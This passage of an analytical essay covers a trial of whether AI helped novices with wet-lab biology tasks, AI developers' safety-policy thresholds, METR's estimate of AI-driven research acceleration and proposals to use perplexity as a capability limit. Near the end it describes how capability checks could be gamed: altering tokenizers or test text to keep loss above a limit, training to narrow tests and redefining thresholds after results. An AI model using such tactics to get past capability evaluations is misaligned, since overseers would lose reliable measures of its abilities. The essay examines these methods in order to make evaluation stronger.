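Even the combined outcome was narrower than a real project. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials from outside or connect the tasks into one continuous procedure. The researchers had also simplified some of the tasks. Participants had to work alone, but a group could divide the work so that nobody needed all three skills, which would make the success rates on separate tasks more relevant.

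### How the authors and others read the trial

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex laboratory procedures but were associated with "a modest performance benefit". The second finding is less secure because it rests mostly on the pooled model and the small steps. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that AI showed signs of helping at individual steps but had no significant effect on the three core tasks together. Righetti takes this as a sign that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had thought from benchmarks alone. But the trial may have underestimated how much the models could help people who knew how to use them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

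The results surprised the experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

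Of the 65 forecasters who learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change is reasonable because the trial tested only one kind of user for eight weeks.

Outside readers have compared the trial with a study of biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on those tasks as novices with only the internet. According to Scale Labs, which took part in that study, the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

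*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It points out that neither study covers a novice who uses AI to design an experiment and then hands it to trained staff or an automated laboratory. Such a novice would avoid much of the difficulty that participants had with physical work. "Biology" is too broad a capability for one estimate of how much AI helps. The ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 aren't directly comparable, however, because one concerns accuracy on questions and the other success at laboratory tasks.

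### Where the novices went wrong

Separating intellectual from physical barriers depends on scoring each step correctly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines how the AI group did at assembling DNA. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer, and then carry out the work by hand.

The original scoring counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12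 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The models had often given wrong advice about the part that people could do at a computer. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. The effect on the combined outcome would also be limited, because only 14 people in the AI group produced a virus. If that number stayed the same, at most 18% of the group could have completed all three core tasks.

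Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is plausible for assembling DNA, where wrong advice clearly held people back. But better advice on one step doesn't show that more novices would finish all the steps.

METR's post proposes running such trials about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as leading biology benchmarks. After learning its results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the 2026 forecast is right, a repeat of the same size would almost certainly find no significant effect on the combined outcome, even if AI helped. A larger trial, or one that also registered the average number of completed tasks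 as a main outcome, would be more likely to detect a real but moderate benefit.

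## Thresholds in developers' safety policies: AI research, biology and a single yardstick

The largest AI developers have published safety policies in which they name dangerous capabilities in advance and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A simulation like the novice trial is one way to test for this capability.

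These definitions are broad, and each company words them differently. The table paraphrases the thresholds for AI research and biology in Anthropic's 2026 policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI calls its lower level High and its upper level Critical.

| Company | AI research | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | Significant help to people with basic technical training (non-novel weapons) or to groups with expert backing (novel weapons) |
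| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat. Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completing the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model could automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost | Help to groups with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm |

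A doubling in the pace of AI progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold, but it would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up, sustained for several months, in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether twice as fast counts as substantially faster.

No single test covers a whole capability of this kind, so the companies test parts of it. For AI research, these include fixing software, running machine-learning experiments and reproducing published results. For biology, they include factual knowledge and solving laboratory problems. Staff then weigh the results with other evidence, such as experts' opinions, instead of combining them by a fixed rule. Google DeepMind also sets alert levels on some tests so that it has warning before a model reaches the threshold.

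### What one failed subskill can rule out

If a capability requires every one of its subskills, a model that lacks one of them lacks the capability. One convincing failure can therefore rule out a broad capability. Passing tests is weaker evidence that a model has the capability, because the model may lack a subskill that nobody tested, or may manage each subskill separately but rarely all of them together.

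However, failing at a subskill shows that a model lacks a capability only if the capability requires that subskill. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. This is good evidence that those models couldn't replace a whole research staff. It isn't good evidence against a doubling in the pace of progress, because AI could double it by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the research questions.

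METR (2026) made a related objection to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR replied that this argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it. It also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

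Bad luck or a poor prompt can also make a model fail a test of a skill it has. Suppose a capable model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten subskill tests, independently of the others. If one failure is enough to clear a model, evaluators will wrongly clear this one 40% of the time. Requiring failures on two independent tests of the same subskill would reduce this to about 2.5%.

### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

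Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes Anthropic's AI research threshold in more detail. Anthropic crosses it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if the pace of progress doubles, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate. Anthropic sets this rate using both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

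The doubling route has three conditions, and all must be met. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

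The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a range of plausible values gives a roughly 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis can determine whether the growth rate appears to have doubled.

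The threshold also concerns progress as a whole, but the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this evidence may not carry over to more complex work. Suppose well-specified tasks make up half of overall progress and improve at 1.9 times the old pace. If the other half hasn't sped up, the average is 1.45. For the average to reach 2, the other half would have to improve at 2.1 times its old pace. There is little public evidence that it has, and Naam describes slower growth of time horizons on OpenAI's internal work, which is some evidence that it hasn't.

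A narrower measure gives a much larger number. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. If research output rose with the square root of code output, for example, it would be 2.8 times as high. Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree. Even doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily double progress, which also depends on computing power, among other things.

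### One speed-up or two?

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), splits the trend by company and reaches a different conclusion. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace rose by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from training models to reason, only later. That would explain the change without assuming that AI helped with research.

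If the new pace comes from a better training method, it becomes the baseline, which is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without significant AI help. The ratio of the new pace to the baseline would then be about 1 instead of 2, with no change in any model's score.

METR agrees that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace and everything else added about 0.2. That would satisfy Anthropic's requirement that AI account for a substantial part of the acceleration, though AI alone would not have doubled the pace.

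A one-off improvement in training should give a steeper but fairly straight line, while AI that speeds up its own development should keep making the line steeper. One year of results is too little to tell the two explanations apart. METR looked for reasons the acceleration might stop, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

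### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's testing, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. It also wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff.

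These statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research. The system card is the better source on whether AI can do AI research alone, and the answer is no. The filing supports only the claim that Anthropic expects AI to help double its pace.

Others thought the company might have crossed the threshold earlier. On 6 November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed it, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

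Anthropic had described the acceleration as less than twofold in the public version of that risk report. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also written privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. "Less than 2" was a fair summary of the central estimate but hid how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was.

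A company has good reason to let expectations count, because it will act late if it waits for clear benchmark results. If the pace of progress doubled today, models in three months would be where the old trend would have put them in six. That three-month lead is hard to distinguish from the ordinary irregularity of new releases. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had identified a significant acceleration in the past only after it happened.

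However, an expectation is hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not communicate because of the redactions. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to act, but weak evidence that overall progress has doubled.

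### Non-novel and novel weapons

Anthropic splits biology into two thresholds. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the one for non-novel weapons, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the one for novel weapons. With a single threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic would have had to give one answer for both kinds.

The two thresholds involve different weapons and different people receiving the help, so the higher one isn't just a higher score on the same tests. A model that explains known methods well to beginners might add little to what a team of experts already knows. Another model could, in principle, help experts with something new but be of little use to novices, who might not be able to act on its advice.

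This affects what evaluators can rule out when a model fails at a subskill. A novice without expert help depends on the model for most of what they don't know, so a serious gap in the model's knowledge may be enough to make the project fail. A team of experts can fill many of those gaps itself. To rule out the higher threshold, evaluators need to find a gap that the experts couldn't fill either, which is harder to establish by testing the model alone.

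A developer can also treat a threshold as reached without showing that the model has the capability. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the lower threshold. That decision is consistent with the novice trial, which found no significant effect on the combined outcome but was too small to rule out substantial help.

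### One number for every capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a much broader yardstick in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026. They argued for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

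Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It is

perplexity = exp(average loss per token),

using the same per-token loss as in the arithmetic example. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, before the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematics problems when it reached about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

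A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. If he is right, one measure of prediction would track the source of many capabilities at once, including ones that nobody has written a test for.

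Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a useful but incomplete measure. OpenAI's figures show that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss could therefore have missed that progress. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

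Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also notes that companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. He argues that limiting pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

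Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's general index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as for the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true elsewhere, such a limit would make one year's progress take about two years. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold if companies put all their effort into the other methods, in which case progress could be faster.

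Differences between tokenizers make the comparison even harder. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, the losses per token are 0.90 and 1.13. This difference is as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the first OpenAI models that solved open problems.

To stay within a limit, a company could make its loss look higher by switching to longer tokens or testing its model on code that is harder to predict. Measuring loss per character would prevent the first, and having an outside body choose the test text would make the second harder, but neither change would account for reinforcement learning.

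### Broad triggers and narrow ones

A broad trigger such as perplexity can respond to progress that no specific test was designed to detect. It also causes false alarms, because a model can get better at predicting text in general without getting better at anything dangerous. And it can fail to detect that a model has crossed a capability threshold if one dangerous subskill improves while the average hardly changes, or if the improvement comes from a stage of training that the measure doesn't cover.

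Narrow tests show more clearly what a model can do, but the conclusion depends more on how their results are combined. If passing any one of ten tests triggers the threshold, each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. Requiring a model to pass all ten would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would miss a dangerous model that failed one test and could work around the step it covers. Developers can also train a model on a narrow test, or train it to refuse the questions, without changing the broader capability much.

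False alarms matter less if the response to them is minor. A broad measure can then serve as a first screen, as Cronbach and Gleser advised for psychological tests. A company could agree to run detailed tests whenever its pretraining loss fell by a set amount, and reserve more disruptive responses, such as delaying a release, for what those tests found. Different companies' losses wouldn't have to be comparable, because each company would compare a new model only with its own earlier ones.

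Both kinds of trigger let a company redefine the threshold after seeing the results. With a broad definition, it can change the baseline, the benchmarks or the weight it gives to work without clear answers. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how far such choices could move the conclusion at Anthropic. With narrow tests, a company can decide after a model passes that the tests never measured the real danger. The company may be right, since developers often learn what is wrong with a test only when a model passes it.

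A ban on revising thresholds would therefore preserve bad tests. A better safeguard is for companies to record the tasks, the baseline and the aggregation rule before testing a model and, whenever they change a definition, to publish the result under both the old and new versions. Outsiders could then see whether the model had changed or only the definition.
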